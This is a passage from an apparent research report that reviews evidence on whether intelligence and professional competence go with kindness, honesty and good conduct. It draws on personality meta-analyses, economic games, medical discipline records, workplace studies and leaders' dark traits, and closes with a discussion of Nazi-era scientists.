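Personality questionnaires come closer to measuring motives, because people report how they feel about others. Most research uses the Big Five, which describes personality with five broad traits. The relevant one is agreeableness, a tendency to be considerate, trusting and cooperative. Psychologists often split it into compassion, which is concern for other people's feelings, and politeness, which is respect for rules of good behaviour. Of everything psychologists measure on a large scale, compassion is the closest to benevolence as this report uses the word.

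Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found little or no average correlation between intelligence and agreeableness. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined 272 samples with 162,636 people. The strongest Big Five correlates of intelligence were openness to experience, at 0.20, and neuroticism, at −0.09, so any correlation with agreeableness must be smaller than 0.09 in size. They also cite a 2007 meta-analysis that put it at 0.00. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Personality-Intelligence Relations*, an appendix to their book *Of Anchors & Sails*, give −0.01 for agreeableness, from 375 samples with 329,621 people.

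Stanek and Ones report that compassion has a correlation of 0.26 with general mental ability among 357,568 people, while politeness has a correlation of 0.00 among 7,747. They suggest that compassion is worth the effort because it earns goodwill that can help a person later, and that people of high ability may have less need to be polite to get what they want.

But nearly all the people in the compassion figure come from a single study, Project Talent, which tested hundreds of thousands of American high-school students in 1960. Meta-analyses give more weight to larger samples. A second appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), leaves that study out, and the correlation for compassion falls from 0.26 to −0.01. The remaining 16 samples contain only 3,021 people, but that is enough to put the average between about −0.08 and 0.06.

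| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | People | Without Project Talent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | 329,621 | −0.01 |
| Compassion | 0.26 | 357,568 | −0.01 (3,021 people) |
| Politeness | 0.00 | 7,747 | 0.00 |

(These figures include a correction for measurement error, which makes a correlation somewhat larger than the one researchers observe.)

The gap between 0.26 and −0.01 is too large to be chance, so Project Talent must differ from the other studies in some way. In the figures that include it, compassion correlates at 0.32 with verbal ability but only 0.03 with the ability to picture shapes and 0.04 with mechanical knowledge. If clever people were kinder in general, compassion should correlate with all three. One possible explanation is that students who read well understood the questionnaire better, including which answers would look good. Another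 is that girls described themselves as more compassionate than boys did, and in 1960 they also scored higher on verbal tests and lower on mechanical knowledge. Under either explanation, the 0.26 comes from one questionnaire given to one generation of American teenagers, which makes it a poor basis for a general claim about intelligence and kindness.

Some narrower traits show small links with ability. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports a correlation of −0.13 between modesty and general mental ability. This may have little to do with character, since people who accurately describe themselves as clever will sound less modest. Politeness correlates at −0.16 with quantitative reasoning. People who avoid manipulating others score slightly higher on several tests, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.13, but lower (−0.15) on a test of how many ideas a person can produce quickly, a skill that is presumably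 useful for manipulation. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variance.

HEXACO, a rival to the Big Five, adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, which is the tendency to treat others fairly even when one could exploit them. Anglim and colleagues included HEXACO questionnaires in their meta-analysis, but they do not single out honesty-humility as a correlate of intelligence. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* (Fries, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) compared questionnaire answers from 617 members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test, with those of three much larger groups. The Mensa members scored higher on honesty-humility than all three groups, by between 0.28 and 0.73 standard deviations, but showed no consistent difference in agreeableness.

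A difference of 0.73 standard deviations is large for personality research, but the wide range shows how much the result depends on the comparison group. Most people who qualify for Mensa don't join, and few members will spend up to an hour on a researcher's questionnaire, so those who do may be unusually obliging. Fries and colleagues could not separate the effect of intelligence from that of being the kind of person who joins societies and answers surveys. A questionnaire is also a questionable measure of honesty, because dishonest people can give false answers.

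### Why small studies disagree

Because the average correlations are so close to zero, small studies will often find correlations of opposite sign. If the true correlation is exactly zero, 95 per cent of studies with 300 people will find one between −0.11 and 0.11. One team can then report that clever people are slightly kinder and another that they are slightly less kind, without either having made a mistake. Journals and news sites tend to prefer studies that find a link, so the disagreement looks larger in print than it is.

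Chance does not explain the bigger disagreements. Colom and Shih Ma's *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (2024) found a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and agreeableness in 299 first-year psychology students in Madrid. Guo, Li and colleagues' *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (2023) found a correlation of 0.29 between intelligence and self-reported helping in 759 students in China. Both correlations are well outside what chance would produce if the true value were zero.

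One reason is that the two teams measured different things. The Madrid "agreeableness" was a composite that gave weight to low hostility and low paranoia as well as to the usual agreeableness questions. When the researchers analysed abilities, personality and symptoms separately, cognitive ability was unrelated to a general personality factor. The Chinese students rated statements such as having listened to friends' complaints or supported relatives who were feeling down. Those who scored higher on the intelligence test also reported more empathy and more mindfulness. This could mean that clever students have many good qualities, or that the students who tried hard on the test were also the ones who gave their best account of themselves. (They were all taking part for course credit.)

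The link also depends on the type of intelligence measured. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) from crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge). In *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, a study of 365 German adults, Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner (2018) found that more agreeable people scored lower on a knowledge test once the other Big Five traits were taken into account, but not on a reasoning test.

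Who takes part in a study can also affect the correlation it finds. Suppose that intelligence and agreeableness are unrelated among applicants to a college, and that the college adds the two scores together and admits the top half. The correlation among the admitted students will be about −0.47, because an applicant with a low score on one trait needed a high score on the other. Real colleges select much less on character, so the effect will be smaller, but many of these studies use students.

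The true correlation between general mental ability and agreeableness probably varies from one setting to another. After allowing for chance differences between samples, Stanek and Ones estimate that 80 per cent of the true correlations lie between −0.12 and 0.09. Clever people may be slightly more agreeable than average in some settings and slightly less in others.

Ackerman gives two further reasons why the links are small. The first is that intelligence tests measure the best a person can do for an hour under pressure, while personality questionnaires measure what the person is usually like. He also suggests that both extremes of agreeableness may be undesirable. If the most intelligent people are moderately agreeable, rather than pushovers or bullies, a straight-line measure like r could miss the pattern. Rammstedt and her colleagues looked for curved relationships like this in their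 German data and found none.

### The evil genius

If clever people are not especially kind, that leaves open whether they are especially ruthless. Psychologists group psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement) and Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation) as the "dark triad". These traits could plausibly go with either higher or lower intelligence. Manipulating people successfully takes planning and insight, but people who struggle to succeed by ability might turn to manipulation instead.

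Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested both the "evil genius" hypothesis and its opposite in a 2013 meta-analysis and found average correlations close to zero, which gives little support to either. A later meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, also found no meaningful link for any of the three traits as a whole, though it did find a small negative correlation between intelligence and the part of psychopathy that covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour. This fits the Swedish results, since that kind of behaviour gets people convicted. Callousness and lack of remorse, which make up the other part, are closer to an absence of benevolence, and clever people seem to show them about as much as anyone else.

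These results also make the Mensa finding harder to generalise. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* cites findings that low honesty-humility is the common core of the dark traits. If intelligent people in general were much higher in honesty-humility, they should also score noticeably lower on the dark traits, but they do not.

Most of this research relies on people describing their own narcissism or callousness, and skilled manipulators have good reason to give reassuring answers. If intelligence helps people hide dark traits, the true correlation between intelligence and those traits could be somewhat more positive than the measured one. Clinicians who interview prisoners and check their files are harder to fool, but studies of prisoners leave out people who were never caught.

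An average correlation of zero can also hide an effect in a small group. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that among people with psychopathic personalities, higher intelligence may go with more violence. In most of the population, it clearly goes with less. Kant's point about the cool-headed scoundrel gives reason to expect such an exception, but the clinical evidence is too limited to confirm it.

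### Cooperation when it pays

Economists pay people according to what they do, instead of relying on questionnaires. The game they use most to study cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos used a repeated version in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). Their participants first took a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers then put high scorers in some groups and low scorers in others, without telling them, and had them play with partners from the same group. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner. In each round a player earned:

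| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

A player who defects against a cooperative partner earns only 2 points more than under mutual cooperation, and loses 23 points in each later round if the partner then defects for the rest of the game. With a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts four rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who defects from the first round, against a partner who retaliates for good, expects 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

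The high-scoring and low-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose in the high-scoring groups until almost everyone was cooperating, while it declined in the low-scoring groups. Small differences built up over time because high scorers more consistently answered cooperation with cooperation.

The difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers made cooperation less profitable by lowering the chance of another round to 50 per cent. If the high scorers had cooperated because they cared more about their partners, they should have kept doing so. When the researchers sorted people by agreeableness instead of intelligence, the more agreeable groups cooperated more at first, but their advantage faded as people gained experience, so in this setting agreeableness sustained cooperation for less time than foresight did.

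Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the same pattern as the experiment on a larger scale. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas played at different American colleges, each extra 100 points on a college's average SAT score went with 5 to 8 per cent more cooperation. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because colleges with high scores also differ in wealth, teaching and the kind of students they attract.

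Such cooperation still has value. A colleague who keeps her word because she expects to work with you for years is a good colleague. But the motive matters when circumstances change, because someone who cooperates for the sake of future rounds has no reason to continue in the last one.

### Giving and honesty without a future

One-round games remove most of the reward for foresight. In the dictator game, a person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger, who can do nothing in return. Giving in this game is probably economists' closest measure of benevolence, and the results are mixed. In *Too Smart to Be Selfish?* (2013), Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues compared students' choices with their academic records. Students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more, while those with higher college grades gave less in the main game but were more generous in a series of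 decisions with smaller stakes.

SAT scores and grades both reflect intelligence, so if intelligence simply makes people generous, it is hard to explain why the two measures relate to generosity differently. Grades also reflect ambition and hard work, and perhaps ambitious students value the money more. Students from richer families tend to have higher SAT scores and can better afford to give the money away. How quickly people decide may also matter, since some researchers think people tend to cooperate when they act on intuition and to become more self-interested when they deliberate.

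Outside the laboratory the evidence is more positive. Guo and colleagues cite research in which people with greater verbal ability gave more to charity, even after the researchers controlled for income, wealth, education, health and personality. Guo and colleagues suggest that intelligent people help more partly because they are better at seeing the long-term benefit of helping, which shows others that they are trustworthy and so attracts partners and friends. They also suggest that intelligent people have more resources to spare and are better at noticing what someone needs and working out how to provide it. All of these explanations could be true even if intelligent people care about others no more than anyone else does.

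Guo and her colleagues also found some evidence for a more generous explanation. In their Chinese sample, students with higher intelligence scores reported more empathy, and empathy accounted for about 29 per cent of the link between intelligence and helping. But the empathy score combined four things, including how well people take another person's perspective and how much they sympathise with those in need. A good salesman can do the first without caring about the customer. The study used only the total score, so we can't tell whether the more intelligent students cared more about others or only understood them better.

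Honesty is easier to test without relying on what people say about themselves. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2017), Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number to the manager of their unit's cafeteria. Each point let them leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday afternoon, so a soldier who rolled a 1 could gain two and a half hours by reporting a 6. Nobody could tell whether a particular soldier had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so the researchers could estimate how much a group lied from its average.

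Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance assessment reported lower die rolls, so they were more honest on average. The result held when 156 civilians reported die rolls for cash. The civilians' answers to general questions about their own honesty did not help predict whether they would lie about the die, which is another reason for caution about the Mensa members' high scores on honesty-humility.

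The die experiment is the best evidence that intelligent people behave better even when nobody can catch them. Foresight is a less obvious explanation here than in the repeated games, but it is still possible. The soldiers reported to someone they would see again, and a clever soldier might reason that a 6 would look suspicious and that his reputation mattered more than an afternoon off. People who have learned that honesty usually benefits them may also be honest out of habit when it doesn't. Still, a purely selfish person who was sure of not being caught would have reported a 6, and soldiers with higher test scores did so less often.

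The table below gives the best estimates for each outcome. The last column separates motive from conduct and adds "detection" where the result depends on whether the offender is caught.

| Outcome | Best estimate of the link with intelligence | Sample | What the measure reflects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction for violence (Frisell and colleagues) | Liability falls by 0.19 standard deviations per test point, and by 0.10 when full brothers are compared | 700,514 Swedish men, including 119,195 pairs of full brothers | Conduct and detection |
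| Self-reported delinquency (Moffitt and Silva) | Lower scores among delinquents, whether or not the police had caught them | 13-year-olds in New Zealand | Conduct, as described by the children |
| Agreeableness (Stanek and Ones) | r = −0.01 | 329,621 people | Motive and conduct, as people describe themselves |
| Compassion (Stanek and Ones) | r = −0.01 without Project Talent, 0.26 with it | 3,021 people without it, 357,568 with it | Motive, as people describe themselves |
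| Honesty-humility (Fries and colleagues) | Mensa members higher by 0.28 to 0.73 standard deviations | 617 volunteers and three comparison groups | Motive and conduct, as people describe themselves |
| Dark triad (*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*) | Close to zero, slightly negative for impulsive antisocial behaviour | Meta-analysis of many samples | Motive and conduct, mostly as people describe themselves |
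| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (Proto and colleagues) | Almost full cooperation among high scorers, declining cooperation among low scorers | Groups sorted by a reasoning test | Conduct, which foresight can explain |
| One-shot giving (Chen and colleagues) | Positive for SAT mathematics, mixed for college grades | American students | Motive, as far as a small gift can show it |
| Reporting a private die roll (Ruffle and Tobol) | Higher scorers more honest on average | 427 soldiers and 156 civilians | Conduct, with almost no risk of detection |

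## Skill and conduct among professionals and leaders

Patients, employers and voters usually care more about skill in a particular job than about intelligence test scores. Among surgeons, doctors and employees, the more competent seem to behave slightly better on average, though this could have several causes. Among rulers, a few extreme cases may matter more than the average.

### Rude surgeons and their patients

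Surgeons have a reputation for being brilliant and rude. In *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (2019), Cooper, Spain and colleagues tested whether the patients of badly behaved surgeons do better or worse than other patients.

A study of 202 surgeons and 13,653 patients at two American university hospitals examined whether staff reports about a surgeon's behaviour were linked to complications after surgery. One report described a surgeon who demanded to know "who's the moron" looking after the patient in room 16. Another described a surgeon who told a member of staff to invent patients so that the schedule would look full. For each operation, the researchers counted the reports about the surgeon over the previous three years and checked whether the patient had a complication, such as an infection, pneumonia or a stroke,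 within 30 days.

| Reports about the surgeon in the previous three years | Patients | Patients with a complication | Complication rate compared with no reports, after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8,916 | 10.7% | |
| 1 to 3 | 2,650 | 12.6% | 14.3% higher |
| 4 or more | 2,087 | 14.1% | 11.9% higher |

The gap between 10.7 and 14.1 per cent amounts to one extra complication for every 29 patients. But surgeons with many reports also had sicker patients, longer operations and more contaminated wounds. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the complication rate for surgeons with four or more reports was 11.9 per cent higher than for those with none, or about one extra complication for every 80 patients.

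The adjusted result is only just statistically significant (P = 0.05), and it may be less certain than that because the analysis was done by patient, and patients of the same surgeon share that surgeon's strengths and weaknesses. Surgeons with four or more reports did no worse than those with one to three, although one would expect more reports to go with worse results. The groups did not differ significantly in deaths, repeat operations or readmissions.

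Complication rates reflect surgeons' skill. In 2013 John Birkmeyer and colleagues asked surgeons to rate videos of 20 other surgeons performing weight-loss operations, without telling them who was operating. Complications occurred in 14.5 per cent of patients treated by the lowest-rated quarter and 5.2 per cent of those treated by the highest-rated quarter. That gap is about seven times as large as the adjusted gap for reports of bad behaviour, so ratings of a surgeon's technique on video predict complications much better than reports of the surgeon's conduct do.

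The link between conduct and complications might not mean that skilled surgeons are kinder. Some of the reports were about poor or unsafe care, such as a surgeon who wiped a lens on the bedsheets and then used it on the patient. Those reports measure skill or carefulness as much as character. Rudeness may also cause complications by making colleagues reluctant to speak. When one patient's blood pressure fell, a doctor from another team started treatment and immediately told the surgeon, who yelled at him for five minutes. That doctor might hesitate to speak up next time. Cooper and colleagues cite a randomised trial of simulated care for a sick newborn, in which medical teams that dealt with a rude consultant did worse at both diagnosis and treatment.

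Nothing in the data supports choosing a rude surgeon over a polite one. But if rudeness makes teams perform worse, good conduct is part of what makes a surgeon effective, and conduct would correlate with results even if surgeons with better technical skills were no kinder than others.

The stereotype of surgeons behaving badly has some basis, though very few surgeons are reported for it repeatedly. *Physician Specialty Differences in Unprofessional Behaviors Observed and Reported by Coworkers* covers 35,120 doctors, of whom only 9.1 per cent had any reports of unprofessional behaviour from colleagues. Among surgeons, 1.9 per cent had a pattern of repeated reports, compared with 0.5 per cent of doctors who don't perform surgery or other procedures.

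### Exam scores and professional discipline

Licensing exams provide a measure of competence for far more people. *Exploring the Relationships Between USMLE Performance and Disciplinary Action in Practice* (Cuddy, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the exam scores of 164,725 American doctors with the records of state medical boards, which can punish doctors for misconduct or bad practice. The boards had disciplined 2,205 of these doctors, or 1.3 per cent.

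Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on an exam in clinical knowledge had about 25 per cent lower odds of being disciplined. If a doctor with an average score has a 1.3 per cent risk, a doctor who scored one standard deviation above average has a risk of about 1.0 per cent, and a doctor who scored one standard deviation below has a risk of about 1.7 per cent. *An examination of the associations among USMLE Step 3 scores and likelihood of discipline* reports a similar figure, 23 per cent, for an exam that doctors take later in their training.

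Scores on an earlier exam, which focuses on basic science, did not help predict discipline once Cuddy's team accounted for clinical exam scores. Perhaps practical skill does more than general cleverness to keep doctors out of trouble. But the two scores are substantially correlated, so their effects are hard to separate.

Much of this link may have nothing to do with character, because boards also discipline doctors for being bad at medicine. James Morrison and Peter Wickersham examined disciplinary cases in California in 1998 and found that negligence or incompetence was the largest category, with about a third of the offences. Doctors who know less medicine are likely to be disciplined more often for such offences. A fairer test of benevolence would count only offences such as fraud and sexual misconduct.

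The evidence on lawyers is weaker. Anderson and Muller (2019) found that Californian lawyers with lower estimated bar exam scores were more likely to face discipline. ABA Journal's *Does California make it too difficult to pass the bar?* explains that they used information about each lawyer's law school to estimate a law school admission test score, then used that to estimate the bar exam score. Graduates of less selective schools may also end up in riskier kinds of practice, such as working alone with no one to notice a missed deadline. Anderson and Muller do not claim that low scores cause misconduct.

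Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes an analysis of disciplinary records from 2013 to 2018, which found no evidence that lawyers faced fewer complaints, charges or punishments in states with a higher pass mark on the bar exam. If passing a harder exam made lawyers more honest, those states should have had fewer. However, states differ in how keenly they pursue lawyers, which could hide a small effect.

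### Helpfulness and misconduct at work

Most jobs have no complication rate or disciplinary board, so researchers study employees' conduct with questionnaires, supervisors' ratings and personnel files. Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014) pooled this research in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance*, looking separately at helpfulness, such as assisting a colleague or volunteering for extra work, and at misconduct, such as theft, shirking or spreading rumours.

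More intelligent employees were more helpful, with a correlation of 0.23, but the correlation between intelligence and misconduct was −0.02. Personality predicted misconduct much better than intelligence did, and the two predicted helpfulness about equally well. By comparison, Sackett (2023) puts the correlation between intelligence and overall job performance at 0.22 in data from this century, down from an earlier estimate of 0.31.

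It makes sense that intelligence goes with helpfulness but not with honesty. An employee needs no special ability to refrain from stealing petty cash, but often needs competence to help a colleague, and people with questions about a spreadsheet ask whoever understands it.

The link between intelligence and misconduct at work depends on who reports the misconduct. Fradera (2014), in *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best employees*, explains that when the researchers excluded self-reports, more intelligent employees did show less misconduct. They admit to as much bad behaviour as anyone else, but supervisors and colleagues notice less of it. They may be better at hiding it, or more candid on questionnaires. Supervisors may also give them the benefit of the doubt.

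Personnel files partly avoid that last problem. Dilchert, Ones and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive ability predicts objectively measured counterproductive work behaviors*, followed a large sample of applicants for law enforcement jobs and counted formally recorded incidents, including violence and destruction of property. Applicants with higher cognitive ability scores had fewer recorded incidents, while education made no difference. Someone still had to notice and record each incident, so this result is open to the same doubt about detection as the Swedish convictions.

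Even so, it is odd that more intelligent people commit much less crime in the general population but no less misconduct at work. *Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior* offers an explanation. Intelligence helps people foresee the consequences of a theft, but this only restrains those who are tempted to steal. Intelligence should therefore reduce misconduct among impulsive, disagreeable or emotionally unstable people, and have little effect on everyone else. Employers tend not to hire people with those traits or keep them for long, so workplaces have fewer people whom intelligence would restrain.

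Earlier tests of this idea had mixed results. Intelligence was most strongly linked to safe working among the least conscientious employees, as the theory predicts. But verbal intelligence was more strongly linked to low aggression among boys who already had good self-control, which contradicts the theory. According to the same article, researchers have found little support for the idea that intelligent people break fewer rules because they reason better about morality. In their review, Nye and Wee (2025) still describe research on ability and misconduct at work as relatively scarce.

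### Halos and cynical geniuses

Any study that relies on ratings has to account for the halo effect. The officers in Thorndike (1920) showed it even though the army had emphatically told them to rate each quality separately.

*Procedures in employment psychology* gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. His ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.64 with his ratings of character and at 0.51 with his ratings of physique. Intelligence has very little to do with physique, so most of the 0.51 must come from the judge. If his general impression of a cadet affected all the ratings about equally, it would account for most of the 0.64 as well, and the figure would be weak evidence that the more intelligent cadets had better character.

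For the same reason, the correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and helpfulness could be too high where the same supervisor judged how capable and how helpful an employee was. The intelligence scores themselves came from tests rather than supervisors' opinions, which reduces this concern. In the surgical study, nurses may have been quicker to report surgeons whose earlier patients had done badly. But they filed their reports before the operations that the researchers studied, so they could not have been reacting to the complications counted in the study.

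The opposite stereotype, that clever people are unkind, also has experimental support. "Brilliant but Cruel", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, tested how people judge harsh critics. As The Dish (2014) describes it, she took two *New York Times* reviews by the same person and edited each to make a favourable and an unfavourable version. The 55 students who read them without the reviewer's name thought whoever wrote the unfavourable versions was much more intelligent and competent, but less warm.

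The students knew only that one reviewer praised a book and another found fault with it. Finding fault may look harder, since anyone can say that a book is good, but it can also be a pose. Amabile suggested that her result helps explain why people who are insecure about their intelligence are often so critical.

Cynics generally score worse on tests of ability, but people make a similar mistake about them and expect them to do better at intellectual tasks. Stavrova and Ehlebracht also found that more competent people tended to be cynical only in countries where they had good reason to be, while less competent people were cynical almost everywhere. The researchers suggest that distrusting everyone may be a sensible default for people who find it hard to tell when someone is cheating them, because it protects them from being fooled even though they miss some good opportunities.

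The halo effect and the stereotype of the cynical genius can both occur because they arise in different situations. A supervisor who likes an employee tends to credit them with other virtues, while a stranger who knows only that a critic was scathing relies on the stereotype and assumes the critic is clever. Neither judgment is good evidence of whether able people are kind.

### Who becomes a leader

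Voters and company boards have to choose leaders based on such impressions. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues tested how well voters and parties choose by linking Swedish men's military draft test scores to records of who had stood for local or national office. The scores covered intelligence and a psychologist's assessment of leadership, based on an interview about qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

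Swedish politicians scored higher on intelligence and leadership than the population they represented. They also scored higher than their own siblings, so a privileged family does not explain the result. The politicians came from a wide range of social backgrounds, which suggests that a country need not choose between capable politicians and representative ones.

Neither score measures benevolence. The leadership interview comes closer than the intelligence test, but a calm man with initiative could still use his position to steal from a town rather than run it well. Sweden is also an unusually favourable place to look for a link between competence and benevolence. Corruption is rare there, and most local politicians serve part-time alongside another job, so politics offers little to someone who mainly wants money.

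Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé looked more directly at bad character in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 92 samples. People with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective as leaders. They were also less likely to lead by inspiring people and attending to their needs. These tendencies went with slightly higher effectiveness in men but lower effectiveness in women, perhaps because people judge the same ruthlessness more harshly in a woman.

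These correlations are too weak to support the popular idea that psychopaths run most large companies. But a weak correlation can still matter at the extremes. Suppose that psychopathic tendencies follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.07 with whatever gets people promoted, and that the most promotable 1 per cent become leaders. About 3.5 per cent of leaders would then be more than two standard deviations above the population average in psychopathic tendencies, compared with 2.3 per cent of the whole population. Nearly all leaders would still be unremarkable in this respect, but highly psychopathic people would be about one and a half times as common among them as in the general population.

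### Why a few rulers can outweigh the rest

It makes sense to ask about averages for employees and surgeons, because one bad surgeon can harm only a limited number of patients. A ruler can harm millions. If 99 out of 100 rulers each do one unit of good and the other does 1,000 units of harm, the total effect is a net 901 units of harm, even though the typical ruler is benevolent and the more able rulers may be kinder on average.

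David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue along these lines in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as rulers who seem to have had high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, and whose decisions led to tens of millions of deaths. People with these traits may want power more than others do, and they are willing to gain and keep it by methods that decent rivals refuse to use, such as having those rivals killed.

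The way people rise to power may also favour callous people who are patient over those who are impulsive, since the impulsive ones will probably be in prison, or at least unpopular, long before they can gain power. Clever people seem to be about as callous as anyone else, so cleverness offers little protection against the patient type, who is more dangerous.

The competence involved is mostly political. Pol Pot, whose government killed more than a million Cambodians, failed his exams in Paris and lost his scholarship. But he was good enough at building a secret organisation to take over the country, and an intelligence test might not have detected that ability.

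One objection is that historians mostly judge these men's characters from what they did. If we call Stalin malevolent because he had so many people killed, we can't then use his malevolence to explain the killings. He also risked prison and exile for communism when it offered him very little, so he was probably sincere in his convictions as well as cruel. Accounts from people who knew such rulers before they had power would be better evidence, but they are scarce and often written with hindsight.

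Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) tests another objection, that institutions matter more than individuals and a different man in the same position would have done much the same. It examines 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Because the timing of such deaths is close to random, any change in economic growth afterwards is likely to reflect the change of leader. Growth did change, but mainly in autocracies, especially where the leader had faced few limits on his power. There was no clear effect in democracies. The study measured economic growth, not mass murder, but the result fits the idea that a ruler's character matters most where nobody can stop him.

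### How selection distorts the link

Everyone in these studies of professionals and leaders had to be selected for their job. That selection can distort the link between skill and kindness, just as admission to the imaginary college distorted the link between intelligence and agreeableness. The distortion is stronger when the institution is more selective than that college, which took half of its applicants.

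Suppose a hospital scores its applicants on skill and kindness, in standard deviations from the average, and hires the tenth with the highest combined scores. If the two traits are unrelated among the applicants and each follows a bell curve, the cut-off is about 1.8. An applicant of average skill then needs a kindness score of at least 1.8, but one with a skill score of 2.5 can be hired despite being less kind than most other applicants.

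To find the correlation among the people it hires, look at each person's sum (skill plus kindness) and difference (skill minus kindness). Among the applicants, both of these have a variance of 2, and they are independent of each other. Hiring by the sum therefore leaves the variance of the difference at 2. But it cuts off most of the range of the sum, and for the top tenth of a bell curve the variance falls to 16.9 per cent of what it was, which is 0.338. The correlation between skill and kindness follows from the two variances:

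r = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

For the new staff, this is (0.338 − 2) / (0.338 + 2), or about −0.71.

If skill and kindness each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 among applicants, the variance of their sum is 2.4 and that of their difference is 1.6. Hiring the tenth of applicants with the highest sums reduces the variance of the sum to 0.406, so the correlation among those hired is (0.406 − 1.6) / (0.406 + 1.6), or about −0.60. A manager looking only at her staff would see a strong tendency for more skilled people to be less kind, although among applicants they tend to be slightly kinder. The correlation among applicants would have to be 0.71 for the correlation among her staff to be zero.

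Real employers usually care more about skill than kindness, and luck plays a part, so their decisions don't follow a simple sum of scores. The table shows how much this matters.

| How the employer picks the top tenth | Correlation among staff if the traits are unrelated among applicants | Correlation among staff if r = 0.2 among applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By skill alone | 0 | 0.08 |
| By skill, kindness and luck, with equal weight | −0.38 | −0.23 |
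| By skill and kindness, with three times as much weight on skill | −0.52 | −0.41 |
| By skill and kindness, with equal weight | −0.71 | −0.60 |

Selecting people by skill alone produces a group whose members differ less in skill, which weakens the correlation between skill and good conduct but doesn't reverse it. An employer who sets a separate minimum for each trait doesn't create a trade-off between unrelated traits either, because a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

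This effect could bias the surgical study. A hospital may tolerate a brilliant surgeon who shouts but dismiss a mediocre one who does the same. That would make skilled surgeons look worse behaved than they are, yet Cooper's team found that surgeons with better results had fewer reports. The link between skill and good conduct could therefore be stronger among everyone who trains as a surgeon than among the surgeons in the study.

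Selection also affects the research on employees. Employers try to hire people who are both able and honest, so the correlation of −0.02 between intelligence and misconduct may hide a modest tendency for clever people to behave better. The exam studies include only people who passed, so they probably show a weaker link between scores and discipline than exists among everyone who wanted to practise. Many of the samples in the meta-analysis of psychopathy and leadership also come from workplaces, so selection may affect its results too.

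Dal Bó and his colleagues largely avoid the problem because they compare politicians with the whole population and with their siblings. It would affect a study that looked for a link between intelligence and honesty among members of parliament alone. The Swedish data on violent convictions are also fairly safe from it, since nearly every man took the test.

Everyday experience may be the evidence most vulnerable to selection bias. The unpleasant people the public hears about are often famous artists, scientists and company founders, because unpleasant people without talent rarely become famous. Anyone who judges from these examples will come to believe the stereotype of the brilliant jerk, even if talent and kindness are unrelated.

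### Did first-rate minds reject Nazism?

The Nazi period is a popular test case for the link between competence and benevolence. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that Nazi professors were "mostly mediocrities" who resented their better colleagues. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions, and takes this pattern as a reason for hope about intelligent machines.

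He is partly right about German physics. Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate, openly defended Einstein and helped colleagues the regime had dismissed. Max Planck appealed to Hitler in 1933 on behalf of Jewish scientists, though he stayed in his posts and complied with many of the regime's demands. Heisenberg never joined the party, and an SS newspaper attacked him in 1937 as a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's physics. But he later worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, so his case doesn't fit either side well.

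But Jordan, who helped to create quantum mechanics, joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, publicly praised Hitler as early as 1924, while he was in prison for his failed coup, and later campaigned against "Jewish physics". They were resentful, as Aaronson would predict, but they had done first-rate work. The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, whose ideas about the geometry of surfaces are still important, joined the party at 18 and led a student boycott of his Jewish professor, Edmund Landau.

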